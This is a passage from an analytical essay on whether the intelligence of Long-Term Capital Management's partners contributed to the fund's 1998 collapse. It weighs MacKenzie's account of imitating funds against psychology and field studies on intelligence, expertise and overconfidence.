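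Competitors confirmed that copying was widespread, and some explained how traders did it. Richard Roll ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, when Meriwether's group was still at Salomon. Mortgage bonds are hard to value because homeowners may repay early, so traders rely on models. Roll watched less experienced traders learn by copying. If they thought a bond offered 0.05 percentage points of extra yield and saw Meriwether buying it, they concluded that his model showed a full percentage point. They then adjusted their own model to see whether it could produce the same figure.

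After LTCM's profits became known, managers elsewhere asked their traders why they couldn't do the same. In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in one month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades by placing the two halves of each with different banks, but a competent trader who saw one half could guess the other. Some trades were never secret, since academics had written about the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell before LTCM existed.

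The firms that copied LTCM created a "superportfolio". None of them held everything that LTCM held, since most specialized in a few markets, but together they held much of it. At first this probably helped, because more buyers made prices converge faster. When MacKenzie asked Rosenfeld whether good opportunities had been drying up over the years, he answered, "Yes, big." In August 1998 the copiers began selling. Most hedge funds didn't have LTCM's three-year lock on investors' money, and Kaplanis said their managers knew that clients would start leaving after a loss of around 15 percent. So they sold positions that they expected to pay off eventually.

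A flight to quality would also have hurt LTCM, so MacKenzie needed cases where it would have different effects from an exit by LTCM's imitators. One case was swap spreads, the gap between swap rates and government bond yields. Fear about banks should widen these spreads everywhere. If the imitators were also getting out of their trades, that should widen spreads further where they had bet on a narrower spread, and hold them down where they had bet on a wider one.

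| Country | LTCM's bet | Spread in June–July 1998 | Spread in September | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrower | 0.52 points | 0.92 points | 0.40 |
| United States | Narrower | 0.41 points | 0.64 points | 0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 0.34 points | 0.41 points | 0.07 |
| France | Wider | 0.17 points | 0.23 points | 0.06 |

The rises come in the order that the superportfolio explanation predicts. France's spread started from a much lower level and rose proportionally more than Japan's, by 35 percent against 21 percent, but both rises were well below the 56 percent in the United States and the 77 percent in Britain.

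Stock-index options followed a similar pattern. LTCM had sold five-year options on American, British, French, Swiss and German indices, and between early summer and September the volatility implied by their prices rose by 7 to 9.5 points. The rise was 4.7 points for the Japanese index, on which LTCM had not sold options. Commercial mortgage bonds are perhaps the clearest case. LTCM owned top-rated bonds of this kind, and their yields rose by 0.23 points relative to interbank lending rates, while yields on lower-rated corporate bonds rose by only 0.03 points. Investors who were only trying to avoid risk would have sold the corporate bonds more heavily.

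MacKenzie examined the fund's thirteen largest positions. He had price data for nine, and the price movements of all nine fit the superportfolio explanation. Five contradict a pure flight to quality, and the other four possibly do. He found more support in September 2001, when the terrorist attacks set off another flight to quality. Traders he interviewed thought that perhaps a tenth as much money was in this kind of arbitrage then as in 1998. Meriwether's new fund, which held similar but much smaller positions, ended the month about level, and no big hedge fund failed.

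The evidence has weaknesses. MacKenzie's tables of option volatilities and swap spreads come from JWM Partners, Meriwether's new firm, which had an interest in the answer, although market prices are hard to falsify when others were trading at them. The year 2001 differed from 1998 in several ways, and the new fund also borrowed much less. More seriously, as MacKenzie points out, traders who marked down whatever they thought LTCM owned in September would have left the same pattern in prices as imitators selling out. His figures compare early summer with September, so they cannot separate the two explanations. His argument that imitators were selling therefore rests on the interviews and on the fund's 44 percent loss in August, before the letter made its troubles public.

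### Models, judgement and knowledge of institutions

MacKenzie defended the partners in the London Review of Books in 2000, complaining that belittling them made the episode less interesting, since greedy gamblers or novices would have failed for predictable reasons. In *Arbitrage* he rejects deliberate recklessness as an explanation, because the partners thought they were running the fund conservatively and its steady returns gave them grounds to think so. He also rejects blind faith in mathematical models as the cause of the collapse.

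Anyone could see the gap between Royal Dutch's and Shell's share prices without a model. The traders had often built the models they used, and they added safety margins to the risk figures because they knew the models' defects. Rosenfeld used much simpler mathematics on the trading floor than in his academic work. He sometimes simplified it further by assuming that bond prices followed a normal distribution, which he didn't think mattered.

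Meriwether told MacKenzie that mathematics was helpful but that understanding how the bond market worked as an institution was "more important". He would not trade on a price gap until he was satisfied that he knew its cause, such as a rule that made insurance companies hold bonds of a certain maturity. Italian government bonds were cheap partly because foreigners had to claim back a 12.5 percent tax, which took time and clerical staff. His group also cultivated the people who arranged Salomon's loans against bonds, because they knew which bonds one could borrow, for how long and on what terms. The firm's stars regarded these people as little more than clerks. For foreign markets, he looked for people who had grown up there, trained them in New York and sent them back.

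Most of this comes from Meriwether and Rosenfeld, who had reason to play down the models after 1998. Roll, who competed with them, remembered that people with better models made more money in mortgages. MacKenzie's case is strong for trades like Royal Dutch and Shell but weaker for mortgages and long-dated options, where traders needed a model to tell what was cheap. Still, he shows that the partners did not simply trust their equations.

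If the partners' real advantage was knowing who held which bonds and why, then in 1998 they failed at what they did best, and they could still have been overconfident. They missed that many other indebted traders held the same positions and would have to sell at the same time. This was a fact about institutions, and their equations were not the reason they missed it.

### Could they have foreseen the copying?

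MacKenzie offers the superportfolio as an alternative explanation to arrogance. But one could also call the failure to foresee the effects of imitation overconfidence, an illusion of control over when to exit. The economists Morris and Shin (2000) warned that risk systems can be seriously misleading if they ignore the actions of other traders. They thought the danger was greatest when conventional wisdom gives everyone a false sense of security about a trade.

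The partners clearly knew about their imitators. They hid their trades from them, raised the correlations in their risk model partly because of them, and saw profits shrink as the imitators multiplied. According to The Irish Times, Meriwether returned the $2.7 billion in 1997 because he thought opportunities were drying up as the market grew more efficient. He saw that crowding would reduce future profits but did not conclude that it would also make the trades harder to leave, which would have been a reason to keep the money.

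One defense of the partners is that everyone else made the same mistake. Peter Fisher, who led the Federal Reserve's response, said in an interview reproduced by Hsu that big market crises tend to reflect collective mistakes, and that in 1998 everyone underestimated the risk that governments would default. Beunza and Stark (2009), in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, likewise look for the source of crises in a new form of risk in markets that run on models, rather than in the blind imitation and overconfidence that behavioral finance had pointed to. This defense is a good answer to the charge of overplacement and to the view that the error was peculiar to geniuses, but it doesn't answer the charge of overprecision, because many people can be too sure of the same thing.

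Another defense is that the partners couldn't see what others held, because banks keep their positions secret, as LTCM did. But someone who knows of a danger and can't measure it has a reason to allow a wider margin for error. The partners allowed for a correlation of 0.3, which turned out to be less than half of what was needed.

Meriwether had expected that in a crisis, investors without debts would buy once prices became absurd, and they did. Top-rated mortgage bonds issued at 0.35 percentage points above the rate banks charge each other traded at 1.20 to 1.25 points above it in the worst of the panic. By his account, a large money manager bought them in mid-October and the price returned to about where it had been. He was right about how the panic would end but a few weeks off about when. The fund was so leveraged that the outcome depended on the timing, and he had borrowed as if he knew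 when the panic would end.

Robert Merton's father, the sociologist Robert K. Merton, coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the 1940s. His leading example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to. In an essay in the London Review of Books, MacKenzie applied the idea to September 1998, when banks that feared LTCM would fail drained it of collateral and so brought about its failure. Meriwether told MacKenzie that he would have understood events better if he had lived through the Depression.

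### Hardie's criticism

Another objection is that MacKenzie accepted too much of the partners' vocabulary. In textbooks, "arbitrage" means a trade that needs no capital and carries no risk. In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, Iain Hardie defines the term more precisely than the recent literature had, and argues that much of what people call arbitrage then looks like most other investing. In his view, nearly all investors depend on what other investors do next. He thinks a sociology of markets should start from that dependence, and that a special sociology of arbitrage is a distraction.

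If LTCM's trades were ordinary investments, whose success depended on other people's buying and selling, then trouble from other people's selling was a normal risk, which weakens one excuse for the collapse. Calling the trades arbitrage may also have encouraged overprecision, since a trader who thinks of a position as arbitrage is already inclined to believe it can't lose. This is speculation, though the partners did tell Sullivan that theirs was a "very low-risk strategy".

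MacKenzie can answer that he never called the trades riskless, since he grants that they needed capital and carried risk even in normal times. He uses "arbitrage" as traders do, to mean making low-risk profits from gaps between the prices of similar assets. This usage matters to his argument because people who thought of themselves as arbitrageurs looked for the same gaps and ended up holding the same assets. Hardie apparently came to find the usage workable, since *A Price Is A Social Thing*, which he wrote with Beunza and MacKenzie, adopts it.

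A second reply is that some of LTCM's trades differed from buying shares and hoping they would rise. A swap paired with a bond has a certain end, the "date with destiny" that Scholes found lacking in the krone trade. But the swaps lost more money than any other type of trade. Even with a certain end, LTCM still depended on other people's opinions because it held the trades with their money.

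## Experiments on intelligence and confidence

Nobody measured the LTCM partners' confidence, and a test of sixteen people would prove little about intelligence in general, but psychologists have tested thousands of other people. If claim 4 is right that intelligence made the partners' errors more likely or worse, people who reason better or know more should overrate their own judgement more than others do on the same questions.

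### How the calibration test works

A participant answers a question with two possible answers, then states how sure she is, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. A typical question, given by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors, is whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. After many such questions, the researcher sorts the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. Here are invented results for 100 questions.

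| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Her average confidence was 78 percent and she got 67 percent right, so her overconfidence score is 78 − 67, or 11 points. A negative score would mean underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this score, so researchers also calculate a calibration score. They take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each row, square it, and average the squares over all the answers. Her calibration score is (40 × 0.05² + 30 × 0.10² + 30 × 0.20²)/100, or 0.016. A perfect score is zero.

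Another measure, resolution, is how well someone's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If she were 67 percent confident in every answer and got 67 percent right, she would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, because her confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer are typically right about 75 percent of the time. When they are certain, they are still wrong about 20 percent of the time, and they have been willing to bet money on those answers.

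The test mixes two of the three forms of overconfidence, because someone who is too sure of her answers both overrates her performance (overestimation) and is too sure of her beliefs (overprecision). To separate the forms, researchers ask people how many questions they got right, how they rank against others, or what range of values they think contains the answer.

### Do people who know more judge their knowledge better?

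Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked this question in 1977 and began with tasks that were nearly impossible. In one, people looked at children's drawings and guessed whether each came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53 percent of the time and 68 percent confident. In another, they studied market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47 percent of the time and 65 percent confident.

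The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on easier questions. It was smallest when people got about 80 percent right, and above that level they became underconfident. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated than other volunteers on questions that were equally hard for both groups. Knowledge therefore improved calibration mainly by making the questions easier, and brighter people were as overconfident as anyone else on hard questions.

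This supports Munger's remark about difficult voyages better than it supports the idea that talent distorts judgement. Anyone who works on questions that nobody answers well will look overconfident, however clever they are. LTCM's partners were predicting price gaps that other professionals had already studied, which is more like the stock task than a school quiz.

Part of the pattern also comes from how overconfidence is measured. The score is confidence minus accuracy, so getting more answers right, even by luck, lowers it. The confidence scale starts at 50 percent, so someone who is only guessing can't be underconfident. Both effects make able people look better calibrated than they are.

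For *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), Winman, Juslin and colleagues wrote to 2,000 randomly chosen residents of Uppsala, Sweden, leaving out the student districts, and tested 213 of them. Participants solved Raven's matrices, pattern puzzles that measure reasoning without words, and took tests of numeracy, the ability to handle numbers and probabilities. They then judged whether 100 statements, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica", were true and stated their confidence in each answer.

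On average, participants were 70 percent confident and 67 percent correct, so they were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. People with higher reasoning scores were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.23, and for numeracy the correlation was −0.33. The quarter with the highest numeracy scores showed no overconfidence. Among people of the same age and sex who got the same number of answers right, better reasoners were still slightly less confident, so their lower overconfidence was not due only to their getting more answers right.

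Reasoning ability had a small effect. Overconfidence scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, and a person one standard deviation better at reasoning was on average about 2 points less overconfident. Many good reasoners were more overconfident than many poor ones. But the correlation was in the opposite direction from the one claim 4 predicts, and numeracy, the skill closest to a bond trader's work, had the strongest association with good calibration.

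Winman and colleagues also asked the same people to estimate their total score. Their confidence in individual answers implied about 70 right answers, but on average they guessed 51, well below their actual score of 67. They also placed themselves about 7 percentile points too low among the other participants. Reasoning scores had almost no connection with either error. Because someone can be slightly too sure of each answer and still greatly underestimate their total, it can be misleading to call a person simply "overconfident".

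The 3-point result also raises a doubt about the older experiments. Gigerenzer and other critics argue that test writers choose too many tricky questions. For example, someone asked whether Islamabad or Hyderabad is larger might pick Islamabad because capitals are usually large. That rule normally works, but Hyderabad is larger. When the questions come from a random sample of cities or countries, as in Uppsala, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears.

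This is a good objection to the claim that people are overconfident in general, but it is a weaker defense of LTCM, because a heavily indebted fund's survival depends on how it does when a normally reliable rule fails. A trader who is well calibrated over a thousand ordinary weeks may be badly calibrated about August 1998, and nobody could tell from the ordinary weeks.

### How well people judge their own intelligence

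Researchers can also ask people to estimate their own IQ and then test them. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between estimated and measured intelligence. Self-estimates therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in test scores, so most people have at best a rough idea of their ability.

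In Hofer and colleagues' own study, 281 people, most of them university students, estimated their IQ on a slider from 55 to 145. Their average guess was 109, which matched their measured average and was well above the population average. They underestimated their numerical ability, guessing 103 on average when their measured average was 113. The researchers suspect that participants were thinking of harder mathematics than the number series in the test.

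Overplacement follows a similar pattern. Heck, Simons and Chabris (2018), in *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, asked 2,821 people in two surveys whether they agreed with the statement "I am more intelligent than the average person." About two thirds agreed, although only half of a population can be above average on a scale like IQ. The excess came from people with less education. Among those without a college degree, 55 percent agreed in the telephone survey and 62 percent online, while the accurate figure for people with a high-school diploma is about 47 percent. Among college graduates, 73 percent agreed in both surveys, when between 81 and 84 percent would have been accurate.

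Education is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish people who think they are slightly above average from people who think they are far above it. The comparison group is also wrong for LTCM. Its partners were obviously more able than the average American, so they would have shown overplacement only if they overrated themselves relative to the traders at Salomon and Goldman Sachs, which neither survey measured.

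### The Dunning–Kruger pattern and its critics

The best-known claim about ability and self-knowledge is that the least able people overestimate themselves most, whereas LTCM is cited as a case of overconfidence among the highly intelligent. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on logic, grammar and humor, and split them into quarters by score. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter placed themselves slightly too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to notice that they lack it.

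Critics reply that much of this pattern appears even when self-knowledge does not depend on ability. Suppose people's guesses of their own IQ average 110 when the real average is 100, vary as much as real scores do, and have a correlation of one third with those scores. A group's average guess is then 110, plus a third of a point for each point its average real score is above 100, or minus a third of a point for each point below.

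| Real IQ | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 105 | 20 too high |
| 100 | 110 | 10 too high |
| 115 | 115 | none |
| 130 | 120 | 10 too low |

The invented people in the table with an IQ of 85 know no less about themselves than those with an IQ of 130, since the guesses scatter equally widely in every row. The table still looks like a strong Dunning–Kruger effect because poor guesses drift towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean, and because the average guess is too high.

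Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that avoid this problem. If less able people really judge their own ability less accurately, their guesses should scatter more widely, and the line relating guesses to scores should be flatter at the low end. The researchers gave 929 people Raven's matrices and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The familiar pattern appeared when they split the sample into quarters, but it mostly went away with the new tests, which showed an essentially straight line and about equal scatter.

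Hofer and colleagues applied the same tests to their students in 2022 and found much the same for general, numerical and spatial intelligence. Only the results for verbal intelligence gave Kruger and Dunning some support, and that evidence was mixed. Hofer and colleagues also report that another team fitted a different statistical model to the tasks Kruger and Dunning had used, and found that low scorers were worse judges of their own performance. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that the 2020 result probably comes from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings into IQ points.

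This dispute hardly matters for claim 4, because on either view the ablest people don't overestimate themselves more than everyone else does. If Kruger and Dunning are right, the least able people overestimate themselves most, and if their critics are right, ability makes little difference to how badly people misjudge themselves.

### Seeing one's own biases

The most often quoted evidence of overconfidence among intelligent people concerns the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less prone to errors of judgement than others are. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several well-known biases to college students and asked how susceptible they and the average student were. One of the two studies had 482 participants. Most thought they were less susceptible than the average student, and the gap was slightly larger among students with higher ability.

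Able students might have had good reason to think themselves less biased, so West and his colleagues also gave the students problems that reveal the biases. A student's blind spot was generally unrelated to how well the student did on them. The abler students' belief in their own objectivity therefore did not indicate whether they were objective. This is the best laboratory support for the cautionary reading of LTCM.

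The New Yorker covered the finding under the more dramatic headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, objects that the magazine turned "ability does not reduce the blind spot" into "clever people are more biased". West's team had stated twice in the paper that most biases are rarer among people with higher cognitive ability.

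Later work also weakens the link between the blind spot and high intelligence. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it and found that it was distinct from both intelligence and decision-making ability. People with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice, which would be a serious fault in a fund manager. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) again found a strong blind spot, in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. The best-fitting explanation was how people understand the questions, so part of the effect may come from the wording rather than from a failure of self-knowledge.

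Intelligence does little to protect people against some other biases. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that myside bias, the habit of producing and favoring arguments for one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence. *What intelligence tests miss*, by the same research group and published by the British Psychological Society, reports the same for framing, anchoring and outcome bias when each participant sees only one version of a problem. In a framing experiment, for example, one group reads that a program will save 200 out of 600 people and another reads that 400 will die. Participants who see only one version can't notice that the two are equivalent.

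Trading is mostly like the one-version experiment, because traders don't get a second description of a position that exposes the mistake. A high IQ would therefore do little to help a partner who had argued for a trade judge how it was going. But he would do no worse than a less intelligent partner, and claim 4 is true only if he would do worse.

Some of these near-zero correlations may be too low because the tests are noisy. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reports that a combined score from fifteen classic bias problems had a reliability of only 0.48, where 1 would mean no random error. If the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two would show up as about 0.33. Better measurement would probably strengthen the link between intelligence and resistance to bias, but wouldn't reverse it.

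### Experts' forecast ranges

Overprecision is the main charge against LTCM's partners, and the experiments on it are less favorable to people who know a great deal. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a low and a high figure that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. They were told to expect about four of the 40 answers to fall outside their ranges.

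Both the experts and the novices, who were students, gave ranges that missed the answer more than half the time. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the answer 44 percent of the time and the novices' 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions that asked for a quantity, the experts did somewhat better, at 43 percent against 36. The researchers attributed that gap to the students' trouble with IT figures in the billions.

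The experts knew more than the novices, but on the percentage questions their knowledge had two effects that offset each other. The midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, which made the ranges more likely to contain it, but the ranges were also narrower, which made them less likely to. Suppose a novice's best guess is typically off by 20 and his range extends 12 on either side of it. An expert's guess is typically off by 10 and her range extends 6 on either side. Her typical error and her range are both half the size of his, so her range misses the truth just as often.

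Extra knowledge does not make a fund safer if the fund borrows more whenever its estimate of risk is lower. If an expert's range and typical error are both half the size of a novice's, and she doubles her position, a typical miss costs her the same share of her capital as it costs the novice. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that is meant to catch 90 percent of answers but catches 44 percent is about 2.8 times too narrow. The Kelly formula divides by the square of volatility, so someone using it who underestimated volatility by that much would borrow about eight times too much. Nobody has shown that traders misjudge volatility as badly as IT workers misjudge facts about their industry, but the calculation shows how an ordinary amount of overprecision could ruin a heavily indebted fund.

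Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review point in several directions:

- Money managers, advertising professionals and petroleum specialists gave ranges in their own fields that they were 90 or 95 percent sure of. The ranges were typically right 40 to 60 percent of the time.
- Professional currency forecasters predicted exchange rates better than well-informed amateurs did, but their 90 percent ranges were no better. Both groups' ranges were right between 40 and 56 percent of the time.
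- Graduate students of finance were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates were, although the two groups made very similar predictions.
- Auditors who had received detailed training in stating probabilities did well. Their 98 percent ranges for account balances were right 93 percent of the time.

The finance students are the clearest case of more education going with worse calibration. They assigned probabilities to six fixed bands of price change instead of giving a range, so their result isn't directly comparable with the others. The auditors' results suggest that training in probability can improve calibration a good deal, although the auditors could also revise their answers, and there were no novices to compare them with.

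McKenzie's team asked another 136 students to predict the results of the first experiment. The students expected experts' ranges to contain the correct answer about 75 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 44 percent. For novices, they predicted 48 percent and the actual figure was 41 percent. People therefore trust experts' stated certainty far more than they should, and claim 4 can be true because of this misplaced trust. LTCM's lenders behaved much like these students when they accepted thin collateral, partly because of the partners' reputations.

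Experts may also give narrow ranges partly because listeners want information, even when the experts are privately less sure. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, to one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it but is too wide to be useful. Investors choosing a fund have the same preference, so a manager who admitted how wide his true range was would probably raise less money.

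*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. Their resolution was low, like the nonexperts', so their confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers to trust.

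An expert can be less overconfident than a nonexpert overall and still be more confident when wrong. Suppose an expert gets 80 of 100 answers right, with an average confidence of 87 percent on those and 77 percent on the 20 she gets wrong. Her overall confidence is 85 percent, so she is overconfident by 5 points. A nonexpert gets 60 right at 75 percent confidence and 40 wrong at 67.5 percent. His overall confidence is 72 percent, so he is overconfident by 12 points. The expert makes half as many mistakes but is more confident in them. If people bet in proportion to their confidence, each of her errors costs more, though her total losses from errors are still lower. LTCM's record of four good years followed by collapse looks more like the expert's pattern than the nonexpert's.

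Extra information can also raise confidence without improving judgement. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 people with psychological training read a patient's case in stages and answered questions about him after each stage. Their confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent as they read more, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 percent. This result comes closest to Buffett's remark about knowing "a whole lot of something else". However, Oskamp didn't compare more and less able people, so his result doesn't show that intelligence makes the effect stronger.

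According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, experts and novices often show similar overprecision. Long practice with quick, clear feedback seems to reduce all three forms of overconfidence, but the paper reports that such feedback is rare. A bond trader gets it every day about ordinary price moves, but only once or twice in a career about crises.

Across these experiments, abler people overestimate themselves slightly less than others do and tend to rank themselves too low against the general population. Knowledge of a subject, however, seems to have little effect on overprecision. Most of the studies of ranges compared people by knowledge rather than IQ, so the evidence about intelligence itself is thinner for overprecision than for the other two forms. The experiments do not support the idea that clever people are generally more overconfident than others in any of the three ways.

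### What the experiments leave out

Hardly anyone in these studies was as intelligent as Munger supposed the partners to be. A random sample of about 200 people, the size of the Uppsala study, would be expected to include four or five with an IQ above 130, and would have only about a one in four chance of including anyone above 145. The tests also could not distinguish among people at the very top. A perfect score on Winman's version of Raven's matrices was only about three standard deviations above that sample's average, and Hofer's number test could not register an IQ above 131.5. A relation that holds across the middle of the range could reverse at the top, and studies of this size would miss it.

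Random samples also don't reflect how people come to run hedge funds. Winman's team invited residents of a Swedish town by post, whereas LTCM's partners had left secure careers to bet with borrowed money, and investors had chosen them partly for their confidence. Even if able people are on average a little less overconfident than others, those who start such funds may be unusually sure of themselves. This would be an effect of who takes the job, and it would apply equally to less able people who start funds.

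The stakes were also low, since students took part in McKenzie's experiment for course credit and the professionals for nothing. On LessWrong, a commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that most studies of ranges don't pay people in a way that makes honest ranges their best choice. Money might make people more careful, but the volunteers' willingness to bet on their "certain" answers suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. Large sums could also make judgement worse by making someone strongly want a particular answer to be true.

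General-knowledge questions can't measure beliefs about rare disasters. The calibration scale usually has six steps from 50 to 100 percent, but LTCM's most important estimates concerned events it expected once in fifty years, or a 2 percent chance in any given year. To find out whether events that someone gives a 2 percent chance happen 2 percent of the time rather than 6 percent, a researcher would need a hundred or more such forecasts with known results. No experiment here collected that many, and LTCM's partners could not have done so either.

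A participant who answers a laboratory question wrongly also loses one point and goes on to the next question, but a trader who has borrowed heavily can lose too much to continue. Participants' beliefs don't affect the correct answers either. Hyderabad has the same number of inhabitants however many people answer Islamabad, but the price of a swap depends on how many other traders have made the same bet and how many of them have to sell.

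## Field data on able investors, executives and forecasters

People who buy shares, plan a household's budget or run a company's finances have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, and researchers have compared some of them by intelligence.

### Finnish conscripts who bought shares

Finland gives nearly all its young men an intelligence test when they enter military service, usually at 19 or 20. The test has 120 questions on mathematics, words and logic, and the army scores it on a nine-point scale. The top 4 percent get the highest score, which corresponds to an IQ of about 126 or more. Finland also keeps a register of every household's share trades. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011), in *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, matched test results from 1982 to 2001 with trades from January 1995 to November 2002. On average the men took the test about ten years before they traded, so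 success in the market can't have raised their scores.

The portfolios of the top 4 percent returned 14.8 percent a year, 2.2 points more than those of men on the bottom four steps of the IQ scale. If IQ made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 8 percent of the time. Giving more weight to days when more of a group's members held shares widened the gap to 4.9 points, which is much harder to put down to chance. The gap grew because low scorers had tended to be in the market at worse times. Above-average scorers were buying into technology stocks until the second half of 1999. Below-average scorers dominated the new buyers from then through most of 2000 and 2001, around and after the peak.

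An early draft, *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (2009), also compared individual purchases. Two days after a purchase, shares bought by the top group beat those bought by the bottom four steps by 0.044 percent in a day, or about 11 percent a year if sustained. The advantage faded within a month, and the top group's sales showed no similar advantage. The researchers couldn't tell whether these men analyzed public news better or heard private news sooner.

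Terrance Odean, a finance professor quoted in Livewire Markets' *Does high IQ make a better investor?*, points out that the three researchers did not measure the high scorers' returns after trading costs, so it is hard to know whether these investors beat the market. His point is fair, but claim 4 depends only on a comparison between abler and less able people. In the published version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), the high scorers also timed the market better and traded at better prices.

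High scorers still made the usual mistakes, only less often. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which is called the disposition effect. For example, a man who must sell one of two shares might otherwise have a 50 percent chance of selling either. If one of them has lost more than 30 percent, a man with the lowest score sells it 20 percent of the time, and a man with the highest score 29 percent. Since both figures are well below 50 percent, most of the bias remains even among the highest scorers.

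High scorers resembled LTCM in two other ways. More than 20 percent of their purchases fell on days when the share hit its lowest price in a month, against about 16 percent for low scorers, and much of LTCM's business also involved buying what others were selling heavily. High scorers followed the general crowd less when they bought, but Grinblatt and colleagues found that each group's trades on a given day moved most closely with those of men with similar scores. The cleverest investors therefore traded alike to some extent, a little like the firms that held the same trades as LTCM. The lowest scorers also traded like one another, so the habit is not limited to clever people.

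The register lists shares but not debts, so it can show that able investors trade somewhat better, but not how much they would borrow because of it. The nearest evidence is on how they spread their risks, and it contradicts the popular lesson. *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2009), by the same three researchers, found that among men with similar wealth and income, high scorers owned more different stocks and were more likely to hold mutual funds. Handley (2012), in *IQ and Stock Market Participation (Digest Summary)*, reports the published estimate that each step down the IQ scale is associated with 3.5 percent more variance in returns.

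### Self-confidence and frequent trading

The Finnish army also gave its recruits 218 statements to agree or disagree with, 30 of which measured self-confidence. High scorers thought themselves at least as intelligent as others and did not fear criticism. In *Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity*, Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009) predicted each man's self-confidence from his ability score, later income, marriage, employment and other signs of competence. They treated the part these factors did not explain as overconfidence, and described this measure as close to overplacement and far from overprecision.

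Among Finnish men who traded at all, each additional step on a nine-step overconfidence scale was associated with almost 4 percent more trades over five years. Overconfidence had no clear link with turnover, the share of the portfolio that changes hands. Each additional speeding ticket, used as a sign of thrill-seeking, was associated with about 7 percent more trades and with higher turnover, so people who trade a lot may simply enjoy it. Every group, from the least overconfident to the most, lost money on its trades after costs.

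This study cannot test claim 4, although the researchers had both an intelligence score and a measure of confidence for more than 12,000 men. Abler men were clearly more self-confident, but the researchers treated any confidence that went with ability as deserved and removed it from their measure of overconfidence. This would also have removed any overconfidence caused by high intelligence. The study found a small effect of overconfidence among men of equal ability.

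### What Britons expected of their money and their lifespans

In *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (2023), Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, tested whether abler people expect too much. He used a survey that asked 36,312 people in the United Kingdom every year for a decade how they expected their finances to change. He compared each answer with what then happened, and related the result to their scores for memory, verbal fluency, reasoning and numerical ability. Compared with the lowest scorers, the highest were 22 percent more likely to be realistic, about 35 percent less likely to be too optimistic and 53 percent more likely to be too pessimistic.

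Abler people were not only more accurate but also more often too pessimistic, which is the reverse of what the popular lesson predicts. Some of this may be luck rather than temperament, since a person whose income keeps rising faster than she expected will look like a pessimist, and that probably happens more to people in good careers. In PsyPost's *Financial optimism linked to lower cognitive ability*, Dawson suggests, as a possibility still under study, that abler people take in good and bad news more evenly, and that optimism survives when people credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck. Anyone with four good years behind him is at risk of doing the same.

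For Dawson's later study, *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), a representative sample of 3,946 people over 50 in England estimated their probability of surviving, and the study compared their estimates with official mortality statistics. According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), the errors of the 2.5 percent with the lowest IQ scores were more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5 percent. Low scorers' answers also varied more at random.

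The researchers also used genetic variants associated with higher IQ, and their results held up. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, so people with more of them resemble the treated group in an experiment. One weakness is that mortality tables describe people in general, so a woman with a bad heart who gives herself a low chance of reaching 85 may be right and still count as wrong. If illness is more common among low scorers, it could explain part of the gap, and the genetic test wouldn't remove this effect if the same variants affect health.

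Both British studies contradict claim 4 for ordinary people thinking about their own lives. They involve no expertise, no rivals and no borrowed money.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

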